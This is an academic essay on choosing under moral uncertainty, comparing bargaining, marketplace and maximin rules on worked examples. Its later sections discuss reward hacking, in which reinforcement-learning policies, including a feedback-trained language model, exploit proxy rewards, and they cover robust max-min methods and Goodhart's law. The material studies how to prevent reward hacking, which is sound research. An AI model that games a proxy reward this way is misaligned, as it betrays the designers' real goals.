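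The robot starts with 60% credence in a theory that always relies on calculating consequences and 40% in a theory that uses rules where it has them and calculation otherwise. The second theory has a rule about saving lives that applies to the patient but not to the insulin. For each room, Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 if the theory relies on calculation there, then rescale the credences to add up to 1.

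| | Value if the robot calculates | Value if it uses rules where possible | Adjusted credences | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 4 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.87 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible for a broad class of rules when context can adjust the credences freely for each action. They compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. They cite the well-known case of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments but men had the higher rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

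Szabo and Modgil conclude that the reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, but in the robot's case it depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from both values given by the theory with rules, its preferences stay the same, but the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0. An ordinary weighted sum doesn't have this problem because it uses the same weights for every option, so adding a constant to one theory's values can't change the winner. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, it would go to the left room whatever those credences were. It can still trust a theory less when time is short, as long as it applies the same adjustment to every option.

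## Bargaining between the members

The delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament negotiate before they vote, but Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would reach. In 1950, John Nash proposed what became economists' standard answer, a formula that selects one outcome from everything a group of bargainers could agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the formula to moral uncertainty, with moral theories as the bargainers. Unlike a vote on rankings, it accounts for how much each theory would gain, and it does so without a common scale.

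### The Nash solution

A bargaining problem consists of the results the members could agree on, including lotteries, and a *default*, the option that stands if they agree on nothing. Bargaining theorists call the default the disagreement point. Suppose the agent has credence pᵢ in member i, which would get dᵢ under the default. The *asymmetric Nash solution* is the result x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ,

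where uᵢ(x) is member i's expected utility. Results that leave any member below its default don't count.

Suppose u1 and u2 are rival theories, the menu is {A, B, C}, and the default is worth 0 to both. With equal credences, C scores √7 × √7 = 7, and a fair coin toss between A and B scores 5. A and B each score 0 because each gives one member no gain.

C remains the solution for any credence in u1 from 0.3 to 0.7. Replacing C with a lottery that gives a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of C raises u1's gain by about 0.43% and lowers u2's by 1%. The score therefore rises only if the credence in u1 is more than 7/3 times the credence in u2, which requires a credence in u1 above 0.7. When that credence is 0.8, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C, worth about 8 on u1 and 4.7 on u2.

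Multiplying u1 by 10 multiplies every score by the same number, so the winner stays the same. Adding a constant to u1 raises the result and the default equally, so the gain over the default stays the same. If the agent splits a theory into two identical versions, their exponents add up to the original exponent, so the scores don't change. A developer gains nothing by submitting a second copy of A or a slightly worse site nearby, unless the new site changes the default.

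The Nash solution still maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as every efficient result does. Each member's weight is its credence divided by its gain, so multiplying u1 by 10 cuts that member's weight to a tenth. The bargain therefore determines the exchange rate between the utilities. But a planner who holds two values has no credences to use as exponents. If every member gets the same exponent, the result depends on how many members the planner lists, as in a vote.

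The formula's choice also depends on whether lotteries are allowed. When the options are A, B and D, a coin toss between A and B scores 5 and D scores 4. If the planner isn't authorized to toss a coin, the formula picks D, even though no weights make D the best site.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four conditions from which Nash derived the version of his bargaining solution with equal exponents. The conditions are that rescaling a member's utilities doesn't change the solution, no available alternative is unanimously preferred to it, bargainers in identical positions get the same utility, and removing any option other than the solution doesn't change the solution.

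Some theorists reject the last condition because a bargainer's aspirations may depend on the best result it could get. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which also needs no common scale, gives every member the same share of its largest possible gain. On {A, B, C}, with equal credences and a default of (0, 0), it also selects C, which gives each member 70% of its best result. If A becomes unavailable, the most u1 can get falls to 7, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to a lottery with a 23% chance of B and a 77% chance of C, while the Nash solution stays at C.

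### What happens without a deal

A bargaining rule needs a default, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. When two companies fail to agree, for example, each goes back to its own business. Moral theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what their default would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever default makes the rule give good answers. One candidate they discuss gives each member its worst available result. Another is a *random dictator*, a draw in which each member's chance of making the choice equals the agent's credence in it. The default can also come from outside the bargain, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing.

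The table shows how the default affects the choice from {A, B, C}. In the last row, the planner has already started building, and doing nothing would leave a half-finished estate worth (6, 1).

| Default | Credences in u1 for which C is the solution |
|---|---|
| Each member's worst result, (0, 0) | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Random dictator | About 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Half-finished estate, (6, 1) | About 0.07 to 0.28 |

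The random dictator narrows the range because it uses the credences twice, first to set the default and then as exponents. Using the half-finished estate as the default strengthens u1's position, because u1 would gain only one point from C, while u2 would gain six. With equal credences, the solution is then a lottery with about a 26% chance of A and a 74% chance of C.

A proposal that nobody would choose can also move the default. If Abdullah uses each theory's worst result as the default for his grant programme, the application for experiments on rats lowers the default on the all-species theory from 10 to −50. The cash transfers then beat the disease project, which would otherwise have won. He can prevent this by taking the worst results only from the efficient options, which also fixes the problem for normalised sums.

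With a bad enough default, the bargaining solution can even be the option favored by a theory in which the agent has almost no credence. Suppose the planner has 99% credence in u1 and 1% in u2, and must choose between sites A and B. Without a deal, the outcome is worth −1,000 to u1 and 0 to u2. Compared with that default, u1 gains almost as much from B (1,000 points) as from A (1,010), while u2 gains 10 points from B and nothing from A. The solution is to choose B with probability 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear whether the examples that make people worry about fanaticism have defaults like this.

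### One bargain or two

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection concerns how the agent divides up its decisions. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
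|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with each theory's worst result as the default. When two theories disagree about two options, the solution is a lottery that gives each theory's favourite a chance equal to her credence in that theory. She therefore tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where the money goes, which is worth 0 on average under both theories. If she instead bargains over all four combinations at once, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This is worth 9 under both theories, because each gets its preferred option on the issue that matters more to it.

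Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. In principle, Jenny should bargain over a plan for her whole life, but nobody can make such a plan, and any smaller set of choices to bargain over seems arbitrary. Weighted sums with fixed exchange rates avoid the problem when the theories treat the two issues as separate. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the problem remains for sums that the agent normalises afresh for each decision.

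Separate bargains can also lead to a plan that is worse on every theory than another available plan. In Gustafsson's example, an agent reads an argument for one of two theories and then chooses between a bold and a safe option. If the default is each theory's worst result, the agent chooses the bold option 60% of the time. This plan is worth 3.64 on each theory, while always choosing the safe option is worth 4. With a default of 0 for both theories, the agent would always choose the safe option. Whether the agent makes this mistake therefore depends on the default, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

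Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should bargain over all the plans it is able to decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain once over all four and accept the compromise. Almost nobody can decide on a plan for a whole life, so the rule doesn't require one. This limit is reasonable, but it means two people with the same values and options may have to act differently because one can plan further ahead. The rule also doesn't help with a second choice that Jenny didn't expect when she made the first.

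### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

Maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising

p₁ log(u₁(x) − d₁) + … + pₙ log(uₙ(x) − dₙ),

which is the expected logarithm of the gain. Each extra point adds less to the logarithm than the one before, so the rule prefers a moderate gain on every theory to a large gain on one and a small gain on another. In other words, it avoids moral risk.

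Suppose one option is worth 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second if a fair coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Another option is worth 2 under the first theory and 1 under the second either way. With equal credence in the two theories, both options have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. If the default is worth 0 under both theories, Nash's formula gives the first option 1.5, because it is worth 1.5 on average under each theory, and the second about 1.41.

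This aversion to risk may not explain why many donors who are unsure between two causes want to support both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can fund work on poverty or on animal welfare and thinks each extra pound does as much good as the last. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, he gives everything to one cause, unless the two tie. With worst results as the default, the Nash solution divides the money in proportion to his credences. But it also allows him to toss a coin weighted by those credences and give the whole budget to the winner, since on each theory this has the same expected utility as dividing the money.

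Few people who want to split a budget would be equally happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. One could reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would still be divided between the causes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would rather settle what one uncertain person should do before considering coordination between donors. They object that the rule favours a gamble between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as strongly as an option that is safe on every theory.

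The rule also breaks Independence, because it can rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. With equal credences and a default of (0, 0), A and B tie at 0. Independence implies that a fair coin toss between them should tie with both, but the toss scores 5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms of expected utility.

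It does have a practical drawback, however. Suppose the planner tosses the coin, gets A, and can keep it or give up a tenth of a point on each score to toss again. The formula gives 0 for keeping A and 4.9 for another toss, so the planner tosses again, and it will want to do the same after the next toss, whichever site comes up. Both members would have preferred a plan to toss once and accept the result. The planner can avoid the loss by bargaining over whole plans and keeping to the agreement, but not by applying the formula afresh at each choice.

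In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, because of small worlds and the way the rule treats risk. They leave the question open in the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024.

### A budget for each theory

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different default. In their starting example, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, follows a similar policy, which it calls worldview diversification.

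Under Moral Marketplace Theory, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or trade with each other. Jane's two representatives have nothing to trade, so each funds its favourite charity.

Sometimes the theories would waste the money by spending it separately. Suppose Jane is instead torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong and favours contraception. Both theories also see some value in bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are

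10f − 10c + 3m for total utilitarianism, and
−10f + 10c + 3m for anti-natalism.

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both theories get 0. The product of the two gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to bed nets and both theories get 3. The exponents are equal here because Jane's credences already determine how much each representative owns.

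The deal changes if Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism. Its representative can get 6 without a deal, so it refuses to put everything into bed nets for a value of 3. The Nash solution gives about 56% to fertility, 44% to bed nets and nothing to contraception. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, suggests that a representative with £1,000 may refuse to compromise with an opposing one that has £1, and let the other slightly counteract its spending. But both would still gain if each moved £1 to a cause they both value, because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

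Plant argues that moral theories can trade influence over time. Someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong might order the salad, because the theory that permits meat has little at stake in the choice. In return, the person could later do more of the charity work that theory favors.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a more detailed version, with a numerical example. An agent will receive 100 units of money twice. The first time it can buy D or E, and the second time E or F. One theory values each unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, while the other values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If the agent has equal credence in the two theories and their representatives make no deal, the outcome is worth 750 by each theory. If the representatives agree to spend everything on D the first time and on F the second, it is worth 1,100 by each.

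Lloyd argues that the earlier defaults unfairly penalise risk-averse theories. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the health theory values its share of the budget at the square root of that share, getting 36% for certain is as good as a 60% chance of getting all of it. Health therefore has a weak bargaining position when the default is a random dictator, and the Nash solution gives it only half the budget. If the default is each theory's worst result, health gets about 43%. If each theory instead owns a share equal to its credence from the start, health gets 60% whatever its attitude to risk.

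The Nash solution also requires every theory to value lotteries by their expected utility, which some moral theories reject. Lloyd replaces the Nash solution with a rule called *Position Maximin*. The agent lists the efficient deals that leave every theory at least as well off as the default. For each theory, it scores each deal by the share of deals on the list that the theory ranks no higher than that deal. It then picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. If two theories rank three deals in opposite orders, the agent picks the deal that both rank second.

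This rule uses only rankings, so it shares a weakness with the Borda count: adding similar options can change the result. If we add two deals that are nearly the same as the first theory's favourite, each slightly worse for that theory and slightly better for the other, one of the new deals wins. Lloyd doesn't claim that Position Maximin is necessarily the best rule.

Neither version of the marketplace responds if an agent becomes convinced that everything matters a hundred times as much under one of its theories. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks the sizes of values under different theories can't be compared. If he is right, the rule discards no real information. But when the members share a common scale, such as when they are rival estimates of the same profit in pounds, a bargaining rule that ignores the scale discards useful information.

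### Choices that can't be divided

Jane can divide her money, but many moral choices allow no such compromise. In an example by Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent pushes a man called George in front of it. The agent has 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it, but can't divide the action in proportion to those credences.

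Kaczmarek and colleagues consider two ways to extend their theory. In the first, each representative gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence, and the winner decides. The representatives may make contracts before the draw, but in this case they have nothing to trade, so the agent pushes George with a probability of 10%. One of the philosophers finds this result plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

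In the second extension, the agent only imagines the draw, as in proportional chances voting, and takes the option most likely to win it. It therefore doesn't push George. But if Gustafsson's agent considers each choice separately, it always takes the bold option, which is the same mistake as under "my favourite theory".

Proportional division can be disastrous in a *Jackson case*, named after Frank Jackson, in which the agent should choose an option it knows isn't the best because every other option is too risky. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. The agent has a pile of bricks and equal credence in Peter Singer's view that every animal counts equally and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

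| What the agent blocks | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| The giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| The canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Part of each shaft | 0 | 0 |

If the agent split the bricks evenly between the shafts that the two views favor blocking, every animal would die. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent should treat this as a choice between four options rather than as a division of bricks. Without a deal, the lottery tickets give each view's representative an even chance of choosing, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both representatives do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, which is also the Nash solution.

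Contracts like this are harder to maintain when credences change. Suppose that, in Lloyd's example with D, E and F, the agent spends the first 100 units on D and then loses all credence in the theory that favours F. The representatives had agreed to spend the second 100 units on F, but Lloyd thinks the agent should no longer do so, because its past credences shouldn't govern what it does now. Instead, Lloyd thinks that at each choice the agent should work out what the representatives would have agreed if it had always had its present credences and evidence.

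So the second theory gives up its share on the first occasion and gets nothing in return. Lloyd's model still allows the first trade because it assumes that the representatives expect later contracts to be enforced. The problem is clearest for Gustafsson's agent. Before it reads the argument, both theories would gain from an agreement always to choose the safe option. Afterwards, the agent must work out the bargain again as if it had always known which theory the argument would support. That leaves a 60% chance of the bold option, a plan that was worse than always choosing the safe option according to both theories.

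## Protecting the worst-off member

In Lloyd's Position Maximin, a deal's score is based on its rank under the theory that ranks it worst. Three older rules also depend on the worst-off member, but they use the members' utilities instead of their rankings.

*Maximin* picks the option whose lowest utility is highest. This is Levi's security criterion applied to the whole menu. The *lowest-gain rule* picks the option whose smallest gain is largest, where a member's gain is its utility from the option minus its utility from the default. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where a member's regret is its highest available utility minus its utility from the option.

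Suppose the default is worth 0 to both members, so each member's gain equals its utility. Each member's best result is 10 on both {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, so the regrets below apply to either menu.

| Option | Utilities | Lowest utility or gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |
| C | (7, 7) | 7 | 3 |
| D | (4, 4) | 4 | 6 |
| Fair coin toss between A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

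All three rules pick C from {A, B, C} and D from {A, B, D}, although no weights make D the best site. If the planner may use lotteries, all three still pick C from the first menu but pick the coin toss instead of D from the second.

### After the coin lands

Both members prefer a coin toss between A and B to site D. After the toss, maximality permits the planner to swap the chosen site for D. Maximin requires the swap, because D's lowest score is 4 and the lowest score for both A and B is 0.

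The lowest-gain rule has the same problem if the default stays at (0, 0). If the default is whatever the planner now holds, the planner keeps A, because the swap would lower u1 by six points. Minimax regret also keeps A, since A's largest regret on {A, D} is 4 and D's is 6. But minimax regret then picks D when B is available and A when it isn't.

Maximin can also miss large gains when the planner makes decisions separately. Suppose one decision offers either 10 points of housing or 1 point each of housing and wildlife, and the next offers either 10 points of wildlife or 1 point of each. A planner using maximin takes 1 point of each both times, for a total of 2 points of each. A planner using minimax regret takes the 10-point option both times and ends up with 10 points of each.

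Minimax regret can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a trustee considers three proposals one at a time, and each gives a different heir 3 points but takes 2 points from each of the other two. Rejecting a proposal causes a maximum regret of 3 and accepting it causes a maximum regret of 2, so the trustee accepts all three, and every heir ends up a point worse off. Choosing among whole plans would prevent all of these losses, but only if the agent knows which choices are coming.

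### Which scales matter

Adding a constant to u2 can change maximin's choice between A and C, as we saw at the start. The other two rules subtract one of a member's scores from another before comparing members, so the constant cancels out.

All three rules depend on the units of the utility functions. If we multiply u1 by 10, C's largest regret rises from 3 to 30 while A's stays at 10, so minimax regret now picks A. Maximin and the lowest-gain rule still pick C from {A, B, C}, but only because A scores 0 on u2. In a choice between A+ and C, multiplying u2 by 12 makes the scores (11, 12) and (7, 84), and both rules switch from C to A+. Multiplying u1 by 10 also changes the best lottery between A and B under maximin from a fair toss to one that selects B with probability 10/11.

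Lockhart's normalisation gives every member's utilities the same range. The winner then no longer depends on the units, but an option that nobody would choose can change it. The shares of its range that a member gains and misses add up to one, so minimax regret becomes the same rule as the lowest-gain rule with each member's worst result as the default.

These rules have an advantage over voting and weighted sums because they need neither credences nor a count of the members. For example, adding the average of u1 and u2 as a third member doesn't change what the rules choose, because its score is never below the lower of the other two and its regret is never above the larger of theirs.

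### Completing a ranking by caution

Maximin follows from one way of filling in missing preferences. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent with one utility function and several probability distributions. The agent has an incomplete ranking, which contains the comparisons it could convince other people of, and a complete ranking, which guides its choices.

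Two conditions connect the complete ranking to the incomplete one. *Consistency* requires the complete ranking to preserve every comparison in the incomplete one. *Caution* requires the agent to treat a sure thing as at least as good as a gamble, unless the gamble is already at least as good in the incomplete ranking.

The earlier coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%. For someone who values a bet at its average payoff, a bet that pays $10 on heads is worth between $2.80 and $7. The bet is better than a sure $2.70 under every distribution, so by Consistency the agent favours the bet. It is worse than a sure $2.90 under at least one distribution, so by Caution the agent favours the money. The same reasoning applies to any sum below or above $2.80, so the agent must value the bet at exactly $2.80, its lowest expected value. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard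 conditions, the agent ranks all gambles this way. *Objective rationality* (2016) explains that Consistency lets both rankings use the same utility function, and Caution gives them the same set of probabilities.

This argument needs sure things whose value is not in dispute. The planner has none among the sites, because u1 and u2 disagree about A even when the planner is certain to get it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, solve this for lotteries over money. Every member of their committee prefers more money to less, but the members disagree about risk. A member's *certainty equivalent* for a lottery is the sure sum that it considers exactly as good. *Cautious expected utility* values a lottery p at the lowest certainty equivalent in the committee W:

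V(p) = inf c(p, v), taken over every v in W.

Suppose one member values money at its amount and another at its square root. A fair coin toss between nothing and $100 is worth $50 to the first member. For the second, the toss has an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of $25, so it is worth $25. The cautious agent uses the lower value, $25. Multiplying the second member's utilities by 10 raises both the expected utility of the toss and the utility of $25 to 50, so the toss is still worth $25. Converting utilities into money therefore removes the problem of scales, which would remain if the agent took the lowest expected utility.

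Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an incomplete ranking of money lotteries has exactly one cautious completion if it places more money above less and meets the conditions of the multi-utility theorem. That completion is cautious expected utility, applied to the same committee of utility functions. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) describes cautious preferences as the least risk-averse preferences that are at least as risk averse as every member's.

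### The cost is Independence

An agent that completes its preferences by caution has to give up Independence. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two bets on two states about which the agent knows nothing. One pays 1 in the first state and the other pays 1 in the second, so the agent treats them as equal. Mixing each bet half and half with the first bet leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into a sure payment of one half. A cautious agent prefers the sure payment, although Independence requires it to remain indifferent. Gilboa and colleagues keep only a weaker condition, under which mixing two options with the same sure thing doesn't change the agent's preference between them.

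For money lotteries, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use *negative certainty independence*. If an agent considers a lottery at least as good as a sure sum, mixing both with a third lottery must not reverse that judgement. The agent may still prefer a sure sum to a lottery and reverse that preference after mixing, as many people do. In a well-known experiment, more than half of 95 subjects preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce these choices with a committee of only two utility functions. This supports the theory as a description of people, but the theory is less attractive as advice, because the loss of Independence is why the planner who tosses for A or B then has to accept D.

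*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the model to bundles of goods. Someone unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 will pay at most $1 for one, but won't sell one for less than $2. People in experiments often show this gap, and it tends to be smaller for familiar goods, as we would expect if doubt about the trade-off causes it. The model still requires a common unit, and money works only because the members agree about its value. The planner could use this method if u1 and u2 both assigned every site a price, but their housing and wildlife scores don't provide those prices.

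### One extreme member

Suppose an agent with a committee of a hundred members must decide whether to build on a site. Building is worth 7 to ninety-nine members and −1 to the last one, and leaving the site empty is worth 0 to everyone. An agent following maximin leaves it empty, however little credence it has in the dissenting member. In a large and varied committee, almost any action will be bad for some member, so the agent may never do anything useful.

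Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, read the precautionary principle in a similar way. If experts disagree and a catastrophe is possible, a policymaker who follows the principle rates each policy as the gloomiest of them would.

Minimax regret favors building on the site, because the maximum regret is 1 from building and 7 from leaving the land empty. If the dissenting member stood to lose 8 points from building, the rule would favor leaving the land empty. The rule gives the most influence to the member with the most at stake, so it raises the same worry about fanaticism as expected choiceworthiness. It also ignores credences, so even a small credence in that member would not reduce its influence.

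The usual reply is that the agent should choose the committee's members carefully. Gilboa and colleagues point out that an agent can drop Caution, keep Consistency, and apply maximin to a smaller set of probabilities than the one behind its incomplete ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues argue that the committee should contain only the utility functions the agent takes seriously. They also suggest blending each member with a central one. If the dissenting member's score has a weight of 10% and the majority's has 90%, the blended score for building is 6.2, so the agent builds. It would refuse only if the dissenting score's weight were more than 87.5%.

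This reply is reasonable when the members are guesses about one true objective and some are far-fetched. It is weaker when the members represent values the agent actually holds. Removing or softening an outermost member gives the agent preferences between options it had left unranked. If the planner removed u2, it would always favour housing, which is not a cautious way to treat wildlife.

### Maximin over possible rewards

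Engineers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. Designers often can't specify the reward they want, so they supply a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for it. For example, they might reward a traffic-control program for speed when they care about commuting time.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the trained program with a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that the designers can start from. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations the reference policy encounters. *Reward hacking* occurs when a program trained on such a proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The paper's method, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's usual mix of situations and actions.

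Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead prepare for every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. These rewards form an infinitely large committee. They rescale each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, which resembles equalising variances. Every member therefore gives the reference policy a score of 0, which makes that policy the default, and the method maximises the lowest of the members' gains over it.

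For example, suppose the reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four situations, where the proxy is 1, 1, −1 and −1. One new policy always stays in the first situation, and another divides its time equally between the first two, so both average 1 on the proxy. If r is 0.9, an imaginary adversary can choose a true reward of about 0.28 in the first situation, 1.52 in the second and −0.9 in the other two. The policy that stays in the first situation then gets only 0.28, while the one that divides its time gets 0.9, as it would under any other reward the adversary could choose.

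In general, the adversary lowers the reward wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, as far as the correlation allows. The lowest score it can give a policy is

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. In the example, χ² is 3 for the policy that stays put and 1 for the one that divides its time. ORPO penalises both departures, but this formula doesn't penalise the second one, because the proxy fully accounts for it.

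During training, the program runs its current policy while a second network estimates how that policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. A standard learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the formula's score. Liu and colleagues compared the results with those of ORPO and ORPO*, a version that trains the second network for longer. In the table, the reference policy scores 0 in every column, and higher scores are better.

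| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO* | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose monitoring | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Language model trained on feedback | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.8 | Not tested | −0.1 |

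The max-min method had a better worst-case score than ORPO in every environment, although ORPO* did slightly better than the max-min method in the tomato environment. The max-min method is designed to maximise this score, so the true rewards are a more independent test, and ORPO did better on those in three of the five environments. The max-min method's best result was in the pandemic environment, where ORPO did worse than the reference policy and the max-min method did better.

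Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's improvement over the reference policy on the true reward is at least the value of the formula. The guarantee assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy, and that the new policy never takes an action in a situation where the reference policy would never take it. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward outside the reference policy's experience, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there. Even where these assumptions hold, the guarantee is negative in all five environments, so it doesn't rule out reward hacking. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would have kept the reference policy over any of these trained policies, since the reference policy's worst case is 0.

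Designers also have to choose r. When Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1, the max-min method did worse than the reference policy on the true reward in all four environments for which they report a full range of values. In the tomato environment, it scored 0.13 on the original scale, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. They attribute such results to excessive caution, but the training must also have failed to find the best policy by the method's own standard, because a perfectly cautious program would have copied the reference policy. When r is unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample of known true rewards, or minimising the largest regret across its possible values.

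Liu and colleagues also restricted the committee to possible true rewards that are weighted sums of features the designers had listed, such as speed and acceleration, with no negative weights. The resulting policies had a positive worst case over the restricted committee, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They also earned more true reward than the unrestricted max-min policies, 16.46 and 3.65. But the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues tested the policies against rewards that included features missing from the list.

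## What strong optimisation does to a committee's verdict

So far the planner has trusted its own numbers. In practice u1 might come from a surveyor's model, which will overrate some sites and underrate others. These errors matter little when the planner compares six sites. But if its software searches a million, the top site probably ranks first partly because the model overrates it.

### Goodhart's law

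The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* failure needs only random error. If a score is the true value plus noise, selecting for high scores also selects for high noise, and no inexact measure avoids this. *Extremal* failure happens when the search reaches options unlike those on which people tested the measure. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in a gale. *Causal* failure happens when acting on the measure changes what it tracks, as when a company builds so many windmills in a windy valley that they slow the wind. *Adversarial*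 failure happens when other people respond to the measure. According to a story that may not be true, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

### The best of a million options

Suppose the agent scores K equally good options, each with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and variance v, and picks the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard argument to put an upper limit on how far that score overstates the option's value.

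For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K options. Each term in the sum has an average of e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

average largest error ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), which gives

average largest error ≤ √(2v ln K).

The table shows this limit for errors with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, next to the actual average.

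| Options searched | Limit on the average overstatement | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The limit grows slowly. Searching a trillion options instead of a million raises it only to 7.4.

The agent is disappointed here but loses nothing, because all the options are equally good. If their true values also vary normally, with a standard deviation of 1, half of the winner's lead over the average score reflects higher true value. The best-scoring of a million options is then about 3.4 above average in true value, while the best available is about 4.9 above. Searching more options still raises the winner's true value, but only by half as much as it raises the winning score.

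This result depends on how rare large errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that, of normally distributed values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. An enormous error is therefore much rarer than a moderate error combined with a moderately high value. But suppose one site in ten thousand has a data-entry fault that adds 100 points to its score. A planner with six sites will almost certainly never see such a site, but a planner with a million will have about a hundred and will choose one of them however good the other sites are.

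### Averaging several estimates

An agent can reduce these errors by averaging several members that estimate the same value. Suppose there are J members, each member's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is the sum of the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances, each of which is ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², so the average has variance

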